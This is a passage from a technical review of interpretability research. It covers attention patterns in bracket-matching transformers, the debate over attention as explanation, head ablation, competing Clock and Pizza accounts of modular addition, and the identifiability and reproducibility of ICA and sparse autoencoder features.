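Wen and colleagues analysed two-layer transformers in which the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. They proved that, under mild conditions, such a network can predict perfectly at every length only if matched brackets cancel in the second layer. Inserting a matched pair many times into the beginning of a string doesn't change the correct closing bracket, which depends only on what is still unmatched. If each pair added even a little to the attention head's output, enough pairs would outweigh the unmatched bracket.

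This puts a condition on the scores. Let s(x, y) be the score for bracket x when the head is at bracket y. For every matching pair and any two closing brackets y₁ and y₂ that leave something unmatched,

s(open, y₁) − s(close, y₁) = s(open, y₂) − s(close, y₂).

The ratio between the attention to an opening bracket and the attention to its partner must always be the same, so that their attention-weighted values can cancel. For example, if the opening bracket always gets twice as much attention as its partner, its value must be half as large as its partner's and point in the opposite direction. A constant ratio is also sufficient, given suitable inputs and a large enough MLP after the head.

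Many patterns satisfy it, including completely uniform attention, for which both differences are zero. For the string [(), suppose the values of the three brackets are b₁, b₂ and −b₂. Their average is a multiple of b₁, so only the unmatched square bracket remains, and the MLP can predict its partner. Networks with attention fixed in this way achieved over 99% accuracy, although nothing in their patterns resembles a stack. (In modular addition, by contrast, researchers have linked constant and learned attention to different algorithms.)

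Networks might still learn a stack-like pattern in practice, so Wen and colleagues trained some to check. Most had two layers with one head each and were trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. These strings used two types of bracket, nested at most four deep. All the networks predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy. The table below shows the average squared difference between their second-layer patterns on one string of 16 brackets, across 40 random starting points.

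| Networks | Difference between patterns |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with position information | 2.20 |
| Ordinary, without position information | 2.27 |
| First layer limited to type and depth | 0.24 |
| Random patterns, for comparison | 2.85 |

The ordinary networks' patterns differed from one another almost as much as random ones do. In three-layer networks, the average difference was 0.07 in the first layer, 5.07 in the second and 24.06 in the third, compared with 3.33 for random patterns. The differences can exceed the random level because random patterns spread attention widely, while two concentrated patterns can have no overlap. The 0.24 in the table shows that a restricted architecture can remove much of the variation.

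These networks could all be using the same algorithm, cancelling matched brackets, despite their different attention patterns. The cancellation was imperfect, however. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, accuracy was far from perfect, and it tended to be lower when matched brackets cancelled less well. Adding a training objective that encouraged cancellation improved accuracy on long strings. In a further test on incomplete strings, the objective still helped, but accuracy no longer correlated with cancellation. How well brackets cancel depends on the values as well as the attention, so it can't be measured from attention patterns alone.

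A clear attention pattern can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained transformers to copy their input. In one of them, the only head attended to closing brackets, which doesn't help with copying. The network didn't need the head because the residual stream already carries each token forward.

Single weight matrices are no more reliable. Wen and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a large random network can be pruned in two ways to give networks that compute different functions but share any one chosen weight matrix exactly. They add that their results don't rule out understanding a particular model at the level of circuits.

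### The dispute over attention as explanation

The debate about what attention weights reveal began with older models, in which a recurrent network processed the words of a text in order and a single attention layer combined the results into a prediction. Researchers often highlighted the words with the most attention as the reasons for the prediction.

In one test, Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, compared attention with how much the prediction changed in response to small changes in each word. In the classification tasks, the average rank correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for recurrent networks and from 0.65 to 0.81 for simpler networks that processed each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected that the correlations were lower for recurrent networks because these networks mix information from different words before the attention layer.

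Second, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept everything else fixed. For one negative film review, the network attended strongly to "waste". They found other weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same prediction. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed the output by only 0.006. The main exception was a task on hospital records, where the output changed if the network had predicted diabetes, probably because a few words were decisive.

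In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that Jain and Wallace had found alternative weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. They also argued that attention could be *an* explanation without being the only one. Brunner and colleagues' counting argument shows why alternatives were easy to find. The film reviews averaged 179 tokens and the output was a single number, so the attention weights could move in 177 independent directions without changing the output.

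Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the tasks needed attention. On one set of news articles, uniform attention had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 0.960, compared with 0.964 for learned attention. Changing the attention in such a task gives only weak evidence about whether attention explains a model's predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete networks to imitate the original network's predictions with attention as different as possible from the original. On film reviews, one of these networks scored 0.905, about the same as the original, although its attention differed by 0.615 on a scale with a maximum of 0.693. But its attention was much less useful for weighting the words in a simple model that processed each word separately. That model scored 0.700 with this attention, compared with 0.905 with the original attention and 0.863 with uniform attention. Results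 were similar on two of the other three tasks.

Attention did not determine the predictions uniquely, but trained attention did contain information about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention can count as an explanation or not, depending on whether an explanation has to be faithful to the network's actual computation or only plausible. Alternative attention patterns are also harder to find in some tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training did not produce different attention in question answering or in judging whether one sentence follows from another. According to the review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026), researchers came to see attention as a partial but valuable signal that they need to test by intervening on the heads.

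### What happens when researchers remove heads

The usual intervention is ablation, which means setting a head's output to zero and measuring how the network's performance changes. The output must be set to zero before the output matrix mixes the contributions of all the heads in a layer. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this method with one that inserts the zeros after the mixing. The head effects measured by the two methods were almost uncorrelated (0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

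Correctly performed ablations show that a head's entropy is a poor guide to its importance. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Two heads in its first layer had the same normalised entropy, 0.22, on a task that required computing a·b + c. Removing one changed the predictions by 0.076 standard deviations, more than removing any other head in the network, while removing the other had almost no effect. Entropy was still somewhat informative, since the important head's attention was most concentrated in a layer where another kind of intervention had a large effect. The study covers only two artificial tasks.

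In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), many of the heads with the largest ablation effects in Pythia models simply attended to the first token from everywhere in the text. The study excluded these heads to focus on those with interpretable patterns.

Kendiukhov ranked the 324 heads of a gene model by how well their attention matched known gene regulation. Removing the top 50 did not significantly change a score for predicting which genes respond when experimenters suppress another gene (0.701, compared with 0.704 before). Removing 20 random heads caused a small but significant drop, to 0.697. Kendiukhov attributes the lack of a significant effect from removing the top heads to redundancy across the network. But removing whole MLPs did not change the score either, so the score may just be insensitive to what happens inside the model.

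*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) found through ablation that language models' ability to learn from examples in a prompt depends mainly on function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. It depends less on induction heads, although these have an easily recognisable attention pattern and seem well suited to such learning. The two groups overlap little, but heads in one tend to score fairly high on the measure for the other.

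Attention can also predict a network's behaviour without causing it. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. As in Wang and Murfet's experiment, the networks could succeed in training either by checking the nesting or by counting opening and closing brackets. Some networks had heads whose attention distinguished places where the nesting had failed from places where it had not. These networks were more likely to follow the nesting rule on new strings where the two rules give different answers.

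Li and colleagues then replaced all the attention with uniform attention. Networks whose heads had attended to the nesting errors in the new strings became worse at following the nesting rule, while those whose heads had attended to the places without errors became better at it, so the second kind of pattern had been hindering them. That kind was far more common, and both kinds predicted the rule about equally well. In a similar experiment with 79 language models that turned statements into questions, attention again predicted the rule, but removing the relevant patterns made almost no difference.

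On strings like those in training, uniform attention lowered the bracket classifiers' accuracy by only 0.6% on average, and this effect correlated only weakly with the effect on new strings (correlation 0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate on familiar inputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. An ablation that changes nothing is therefore weak evidence that a head is unimportant, especially if the test uses only inputs like those in training.

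## Modular addition: one geometry, two proposed algorithms

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 makes 2. Small transformers can learn it perfectly, and researchers have studied these networks closely enough to compare the geometry of their activations with the steps of their computation. Researchers still disagree about whether networks with constant attention and networks with trained attention use the same algorithm.

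### Numbers on a circle

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Each network assigns every candidate answer c a score, or logit, and outputs the candidate with the highest one. One network had ordinary trained attention, while another had all its attention weights fixed at the same value, so its attention layer could only add up what it received from the two positions.

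Each number enters the network as a list of values, its embedding. When Zhong and colleagues plotted the embeddings along pairs of principal components, both networks turned out to have arranged the numbers in circles, with number a at

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59.

Consecutive numbers are k/59 of a turn apart on each circle. Each network had several circles with different values of k. The constant-attention network mainly used k = 17, 3 and 44.

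### The Clock and the Pizza

The angle of a + b is the sum of the angles of a and b. The *Clock* algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had found in a similar transformer, calculates its position by multiplying coordinates:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb
sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

Attention makes such products possible, because it multiplies a value from one position by a weight that can depend on both. The network then takes the inner product of the result with (cos wc, sin wc) for every candidate c, which gives the logit

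cos w(a + b − c).

This is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others.

The *Pizza* algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues proposed for the constant-attention network, averages the two embeddings instead:

(E_a + E_b)/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and these lines cut the disc into slices. The angle of the line is only half the angle of a + b, so the network still has to double it. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. At 0°, 30° and 45°, for example, the first expression equals 1, 0.37 and 0, and the second equals 1, 0.5 and 0. The resulting logit is approximately

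|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The extra factor makes the Pizza algorithm unreliable when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, so the midpoint between them is the centre. The midpoint between 2 and 8 is also the centre, although their sum is different. With 59 numbers on the circle, no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The following table compares two pairs whose sum is 0, on the circle with k = 1.

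| | 0 and 0 | 15 and 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock: logit of the right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Clock: lead over the next candidate | 0.0057 | 0.0057 |
| Pizza: logit of the right answer | 1 | 0.027 |
| Pizza: lead over the next candidate | 0.0057 | 0.00015 |

For 15 and 44, a tiny error elsewhere in the network could change the Pizza algorithm's answer, but other circles can compensate. On the circle with k = 17, for example, the two numbers are no longer nearly opposite, and the factor is 0.44.

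### Evidence for two algorithms

Zhong and colleagues used two measures to distinguish the algorithms. *Gradient symmetricity* compares how a logit responds to small changes in E_a and in E_b. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so the responses are identical and the score is 100%. For the Clock, the formula above gives a similarity of cos w(a − b), which averages zero over all pairs. *Distance irrelevance* measures how much the correct logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to its variation among all pairs. It is near 0 if the difference determines the logit, as in the Pizza.

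| | Constant attention | Trained attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The constant-attention network fits the Pizza well, while the trained-attention network lies somewhere between the Pizza and an exact Clock.

Zhong and colleagues also removed all but one circle from the constant-attention network's embeddings and compared its logits with both formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance for each of the three main circles, and the Clock formula about 75%. Because the formulas share the factor cos w(a + b − c), the Clock formula would explain about 80% of the variance even in a perfect Pizza, so the 75% figure does not mean that the network is partly a Clock.

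When only one circle was left, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b. The trained-attention network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

The type of attention does not determine which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues trained networks with mixtures of constant and trained attention and found some that seemed to combine the two algorithms. They also found a wide network with fully trained attention that met their definition of a Pizza, with a gradient symmetricity of 99.5% and a distance irrelevance of 0.156.

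### The argument for a single algorithm

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that both kinds of attention lead to the same algorithm. They examine the totals in the first MLP layer before ReLU acts on them. Earlier research suggested that each unit's total is close to a sum of two waves,

cos(wa + φ_L) + cos(wb + φ_R),

where φ_L and φ_R are the phases of the two waves. If the two phases are equal, the total becomes

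(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

Every unit with the same w is then a mixture of the same two numbers, the coordinates of E_a + E_b, which is a point in the Pizza's disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that if the phases are independent instead, the units depend on four numbers, cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb, which describe a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut). Under their assumptions, the Clock's circle cannot occur at this stage.

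They give several kinds of evidence that trained networks satisfy these assumptions. For example, they took one group of units with the same w from each of the two networks that Zhong and colleagues published, and ran principal component analysis on each group. In both, two components explained over 99% of the variance, and the points formed a disc.

They also trained many networks of four types and found the pair of inputs (a, b) that activated each unit most strongly. In this pair, a is close to b if the unit's phases are nearly equal. The main text describes 703 networks "drawn from" the four types, which suggests 703 in total, but the appendices give 703 of each type, or 2,812 in total. The appendices are probably right, since 703 is not divisible by four.

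The resulting distributions were very similar for constant and trained attention. On a scale where 0 means identical, they differed by 0.034, or by 0.021 with another method of locating each unit's peak. (A figure caption gives slightly smaller values.) Both differed by 0.17 to 0.21 from the distributions for networks that receive the two embeddings side by side. Even the small differences were statistically significant.

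Finally, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the topology of the activations by counting holes, which distinguishes a disc (no holes) from a circle (one hole). Networks with constant attention and those with trained attention both mostly had discs in the first layer and discs or circles in later layers.

### What the geometry can establish

The principal components and the holes are both pairwise evidence. The components come from a covariance matrix, and the method for counting holes uses only the distances between points, which a Gram matrix determines. Comparing phases is not pairwise, because it requires each unit's response to each input.

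Two components would explain nearly all the variance under either algorithm, because the Clock's circle and the Pizza's disc are both flat, so the positions of the points are more informative. The Clock puts the pairs (0, 0) and (15, 44) at the same point because they have the same sum. The Pizza adds the embeddings, which puts the first pair at distance 2 from the centre and the second at distance 0.05. Pairwise data therefore separate the two representations easily. For an exact circle and an exact disc with the same w, linear CKA over all 3,481 pairs of numbers would be 0. The disc in the trained-attention network is therefore good evidence that its attention layer had not already completed the Clock's calculation.

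That does not rule out a Clock that multiplies later. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes the Clock as multiplying in the MLP. In that case, its circle would not have to appear before the MLP's nonlinear function.

The remaining 1% of the variance could also matter. Suppose each unit's total contains a small additional wave with the Clock's angle, 0.1 · cos(w(a + b) + ψ), where ψ is another phase. The two main waves have a combined variance of 1 and the additional wave has a variance of 0.005, so two components would still explain about 99.5% of the total. But the Pizza's signal is weak for 15 and 44 on the circle with k = 1, because the main waves nearly cancel and contribute at most 0.053. The additional wave can contribute up to 0.1 there.

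This result comes from a calculation, but Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some units in trained-attention networks do contain such a wave. They describe the attention as a weak nonlinearity. It might explain why the trained-attention network still worked for nearly opposite numbers after Zhong and colleagues removed the other circles.

The difference in gradients is harder to reconcile with a single algorithm. Gradients measure responses to changes in the embeddings, and two computations can agree on every actual input while responding differently to such changes. If x and y are each +1 or −1, then xy and (x + y)²/2 − 1 always give the same value, so a Gram matrix of the outputs could not distinguish them. But at x = 1 and y = −1, a small increase in x lowers the product, while a small increase in y raises it. The second formula responds equally to x and y everywhere because it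 uses only their sum.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the older measures mainly detect whether the units' two phases differ. They find that networks with trained attention cover a wide range on both measures and overlap with constant-attention networks, and they conclude that the two types are very close on every measure. Their own results do not fully support this conclusion. The distance between the two types is only 0.21 on distance irrelevance, but on gradient symmetricity it is 0.775, which their table labels a "very strong difference".

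### When the geometry differs

Networks that receive the two embeddings side by side have different pairwise geometry from networks that receive their sum. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that four principal components each explained about 25% of the variance, as they would for a torus. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) are the same point on the disc but different points on the torus. Linear CKA between an exact disc and an exact torus would be about 0.71.

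The torus also avoids the problem with opposite numbers. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with independent phases φ_L and φ_R can perform modular addition if each unit's output wave has phase φ_L + φ_R. The probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of units grows. Averaging over the two independent phases removes the dependence on a − b. Zhong and colleagues measured very high distance irrelevance in networks of this type, which is consistent with this result.

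Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues nevertheless count these networks as examples of their single algorithm. They point out that the disc is a linear projection of the torus, and that every network they studied maps a pair of points on circles to a point on another circle. But that description nearly restates the task, and a true Clock would also fit it, so this broader claim no longer depends on whether the Clock and the Pizza have the same geometry.

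### From the disc to the answer

Yip and colleagues explained how the MLP in a constant-attention network doubles the angle. Each unit has an input phase φ, and its output phase is almost exactly 2φ. If the phases are spread evenly around the circle, adding up the units approximates the integral

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos w(a + b − c).

Each unit contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve. Yip and colleagues split ReLU into a linear part and an absolute-value part. In the network they studied most closely, the total area of the rectangles for the absolute-value part was within 3% to 5% of the exact integral.

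They also found that the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in that network's complete logits and the Pizza formula only 86%, even though constant attention can only add the embeddings. When they considered only the absolute-value part of ReLU, the result reversed, with the Clock formula explaining 85% and the Pizza formula 99%.

Yip and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to weaker waves at twice the main frequency. These waves add a multiple of −cos w(a − b) · cos w(a + b − c) to the logits. If the multiple is 0.4, the coefficient of cos w(a + b − c) changes from 1 to 0.6 when a and b coincide, and from 0 to 0.4 when they are opposite. The logits then depend less on a − b and look more like a Clock's.

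Zhong and colleagues had also seen this pattern, as additional circles they called "accompanying pizzas", but removing these circles lowered accuracy only to 99.7%. Their 99% fit for the Pizza is consistent with the later result because they had isolated one circle at a time, which excluded the additional ones. The shape of the complete logits is therefore weak evidence of how the network computed them.

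The distinction between multiplication and absolute values is not sharp either, because the same weights can work with both. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network on added embeddings, with 23 numbers instead of 59. When they replaced ReLU without retraining, accuracy stayed at 100% with |x| or x², but fell to about 4%, no better than guessing, with x or x³. Squaring cos wa + cos wb produces the term 2 cos wa cos wb, which contains one of the Clock's products.

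The Pizza's weakness remains after squaring, because the factor becomes cos²(w(a − b)/2), which is still zero when a and b are opposite each other on the circle. He and colleagues show that when all frequencies are present, the logits also have smaller peaks at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 8, the main peak is at 11, with peaks half as high at 6 and 16.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare the way networks combine their circles to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. A circle identifies the answer only approximately. When the modulus (the number we divide by) is 59, an answer that is wrong by 7 scores 0.994 on the circle with k = 17, almost as high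 as the right answer. The same wrong answer scores −0.62 on the circle with k = 3, so it falls well behind when the scores are added. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of randomly chosen circles proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is usually enough to put the right answer clearly ahead. They find this logarithmic trend in networks with trained embeddings or more than one hidden layer. In networks with neither, they find about half as many frequencies as the modulus.

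They also found that separate waves in a and b describe the first layer well in every type of network. In deeper transformers, waves in a + b appear after the first layer, while MLPs can solve the task without them.

### When two algorithms are the same

McCracken and colleagues describe an abstract algorithm whose features "can be computed by very different pizza or clock circuits". They do not claim that all these networks carry out identical steps, so their account is compatible with most of what Zhong and colleagues found. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make the stronger claim that the circuits themselves are not distinct. Zhong and colleagues, however, define the Pizza by the dependence of its logits on a − b, not by the circuit that produces them.

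Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise definition can settle such questions. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which can be carried out by dividing and keeping the remainder or by subtracting repeatedly. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm or two, and the difference disappears on a machine that can only divide by subtracting repeatedly.

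The Clock and the Pizza are nearly the same as explanations of how a network represents numbers and why it needs several circles. Their differences matter more for predicting which sums will fail when part of the network is damaged, or how the output will respond to a change in one embedding. Researchers have not settled whether they are one algorithm or two. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026), published after the argument for a single algorithm, still describes them as qualitatively different mechanisms.

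Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, explicitly include the level of detail in their definition of equivalence. They treat two descriptions as equivalent if the same networks implement both. To test this, they alter parts of each network that do not affect its behaviour and check whether each altered version resembles its original more than the other network.

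They tried the test on six hand-written methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each method. The four methods based on sorting had an average score of 0.43 with each other and 0.01 with the two methods based on counting. The test relies on linear similarity between activations, but it compares whole families of networks instead of a single pair. Applying it to the Clock and the Pizza would still require deciding which changes to a network leave its algorithm intact.

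## What extra information narrows the choice of mechanism

The dispute over modular addition has continued even though researchers on both sides could inspect and change every activation and weight, which gave them far more evidence than a covariance matrix would. Higher-order statistics, sparsity, interventions and weights each remove a different subset of the ambiguities that pairwise data leave.

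### Sources that are not Gaussian

A covariance matrix cannot distinguish between rotations of the hidden sources, but independent component analysis (ICA) can if the sources are independent of each other and at most one is Gaussian. If the mixing can also be undone, the distribution of the activations determines the sources up to their order, sign and scale.

In the two units from before, 2s₁ + s₂ and s₁ + 2s₂, each source could stand for a property that one text in five has. The source is 2 when the property is present and −½ when it is absent, so its average is 0 and its variance is 1. Its cube averages 8/5 − (1/8)(4/5) = 1.5, so the source is skewed.

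ICA starts by whitening the data, which means rescaling them so that every variance is 1 and every covariance is 0. Here whitening gives

u = (unit 1 + unit 2)/(3√2) = (s₁ + s₂)/√2,

v = (unit 1 − unit 2)/√2 = (s₁ − s₂)/√2.

This step uses everything in the covariance matrix, and the sources are still thoroughly mixed. ICA then looks for the directions in which the whitened data are least Gaussian. A direction at angle θ to s₁ reads off cos θ · s₁ + sin θ · s₂, and the cube of this averages

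1.5(cos³θ + sin³θ).

This average reaches 1.5 only at s₁ and s₂, because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1 and the cube of a number between 0 and 1 is smaller than its square. Halfway between them it is 1.06. For the rotated source t₁ = 0.6s₁ + 0.8s₂, which fitted the covariances perfectly, it is 1.09.

If s₂ were Gaussian, its cube would average zero and only s₁ would stand out. That would still identify both sources, because s₂ would have to be the perpendicular direction. With two Gaussian sources, no direction would stand out. Cubes also average zero for symmetric sources such as coin flips, so ICA programs usually measure non-Gaussianity in another way.

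### Why three indices help

The third-order statistics of the two units show the same thing without any search. Let a source drive the units with strengths a₁ and a₂. It contributes aᵢaⱼ to the covariance of units i and j, and 1.5aᵢaⱼaₖ to the average product of units i, j and k. We can arrange these third-order values, known together as a tensor, in two matrices, one for k = 1 and one for k = 2:

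M₁ = [13.5, 9; 9, 9], M₂ = [9, 9; 9, 13.5],

where a semicolon starts a new row. If A is the matrix of strengths, then M₁ = AD₁Aᵀ and M₂ = AD₂Aᵀ, where D₁ and D₂ have nonzero entries only on the diagonal. Therefore

M₁M₂⁻¹ = A(D₁D₂⁻¹)A⁻¹ = [2.5, −1; 1, 0].

The eigenvectors of this matrix are (2, 1) and (1, 2), the strengths with which s₁ and s₂ drive the two units. Many matrices A satisfy the single equation of this form that the covariance matrix gives, but the tensor gives one equation for each unit, and the same A has to satisfy them all. This method works whenever the sources' lists of strengths are linearly independent and each source has a different ratio between the two matrices.

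Tensors can identify more sources than there are units. By Kruskal's theorem, the third-order tensor of ten units can determine the strengths of up to 14 skewed, independent sources, as long as those strengths have no special relationship.

Non-Gaussian noise can also reveal the direction of influence. In the chain from x to y to z, x contains one source of noise, y contains two and z contains three. In the fork from y to x and z, y contains one source, and x and z contain two each. If ICA recovers the mixture and no hidden common cause adds another source, an analyst can tell the chain from the fork without intervening. ICA's assumptions fail for parity because the three units x, y and xy are not mixtures of three independent sources.

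### Finding such directions in language models

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to a million activations per layer from three language models. The standard algorithm converged in only two of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, partly because a few activations were extremely large. It worked in ten layers after they scaled every activation vector to the same length and allowed a few components not to converge.

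The resulting directions were more useful than principal components for detecting concepts, which suggests that non-Gaussianity is a better guide to meaning than variance. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) provides some evidence that networks also tend to learn non-Gaussian directions. ICA on patches of photographs produces filters similar to those in the first layer of image networks, and the outputs of the networks' filters become sharply less Gaussian between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps.

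But ICA assumes independence, and the properties of real text are rarely independent. ICA also returns at most as many components as there are coordinates. Many researchers believe that language models represent far more properties than that, with only a few present at any one time. This idea, called the superposition hypothesis, is the reason for using sparse autoencoders.

### Sparse directions

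A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a list of coefficients, most of them zero, and the decoder adds up directions from a large dictionary in those amounts:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is one direction, and researchers call the direction and its coefficient a feature. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zⱼ,

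where the second term (an L1 penalty) pushes most coefficients to zero. In the popular TopK version, the encoder instead keeps only the k largest coefficients.

The two-unit example shows how sparsity selects a rotation. If we measure activations from the point where neither property is present, a text with only the first property gives a multiple of (2, 1), and a text with only the second gives a multiple of (1, 2). A dictionary with those two directions needs an average of 0.4 nonzero coefficients per text. The rotated description uses the directions (2, 2.2) and (−1, 0.4) instead. It needs both of them whenever either property is present, since

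(2, 1) = 0.6 · (2, 2.2) − 0.8 · (−1, 0.4).

That raises the average to 0.72, and an SAE can't produce the negative coefficient. Sparsity can therefore distinguish between two descriptions with identical covariances, much as it helps with crystals.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, whitened activations before training SAEs on them. Whitened data have no correlations left, yet the SAEs improved on several measures. The covariance therefore cannot determine which directions an SAE learns from whitened data. Those directions could come from real higher-order structure or from the SAE's random initialization.

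*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions under which sparsity makes it possible to recover the underlying structure. With a known dictionary, one can recover the coefficients exactly if they are sparse enough and the directions are distinct enough. With an unknown dictionary, the guarantees also require enough examples and, typically, a starting point close to the truth. Nobody knows whether language models meet these conditions.

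### Whether two runs agree

One way to check is to train the same SAE twice from different random seeds. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using the same data in the same order. They paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize total similarity, and counted a pair as shared if its two encoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and its two decoder directions did too.

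In an SAE with 32,768 features trained on the small model Pythia-160M, 42% of the features were shared across seeds, compared with only 30% in an SAE with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the Pythia features appeared in only one run. Many of these were easy to interpret, so a feature that doesn't recur is not necessarily meaningless. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty shared more features across seeds than TopK SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the features the model uses.

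Much of the disagreement between SAEs is a rotational ambiguity like that of a covariance matrix, which determines a plane of sources but not the rotation within it. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) compares 96 SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but many features reappeared nearly every time and a smaller group almost never did. The unstable features of different runs still spanned much the same subspace and differed mainly in their axes within it. Sparsity removes the rotational ambiguity in most of the space, but not in the part these unstable features span.

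Gerasimov and colleagues also found that deleting unstable features at random hurt the model's predictions much less than deleting stable ones, even when they deleted four times as many unstable features.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found what looks like the opposite, that the most important features were less reproducible than features picked at random. They ranked features by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero. In five language models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

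The cause is a few huge activations that put up to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction, the first principal component. Suppose an SAE has to produce one unit of that direction, written as (1, 0). A single feature pointing that way does it with a coefficient of 1. Two features pointing along (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6) also do it, with coefficients of 0.625, because their sideways parts cancel. A TopK SAE limits the number of active features but doesn't penalise their size, so if it has active features to spare, its training objective favours neither solution. Deleting one feature of the pair leaves the other's sideways part of 0.375 uncancelled, which damages the model and makes the deleted feature look important.

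When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred. An L1 penalty also helped, since it is 1.25 for the pair and 1 for the single feature. In GPT-2, it raised the share that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%. The two sets of findings are compatible, because the features that split the dominant direction between them make up only about 1% of the dictionary and would hardly show up in a random sample. But the correction didn't make the whole dictionary reproducible, as only 44% to 68% of all features had a match across models.

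Other methods have reduced this instability, so some of it comes from training rather than from the activations. Choi and colleagues replaced the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. In four small models, the average similarity between matched directions rose to 0.84, about 18% above the average for six standard SAEs. More data also help. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared Gemma-2-2B SAEs trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, 2% of the features strictly matched those of the larger run, and with 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction was close to its final quality long before that, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features have settled.

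Two runs can make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't prove that the features are real. But Choi and colleagues found that methods whose runs agreed more also recovered more of the true dictionary, with a correlation of 0.90, in artificial data where that dictionary was known. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on part of the data eventually match those trained on all of it, but they have to assume that all the best solutions contain the same features, which is the point in question.

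### Controls that contain nothing to find

A good score is weak evidence if an SAE can get it without finding the true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested SAEs on artificial 100-dimensional activations made from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as they are in practice, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so sparsity can identify a dictionary almost completely under the right conditions.

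Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while holding some of the weights at, or close to, their random starting values.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Concept detection | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

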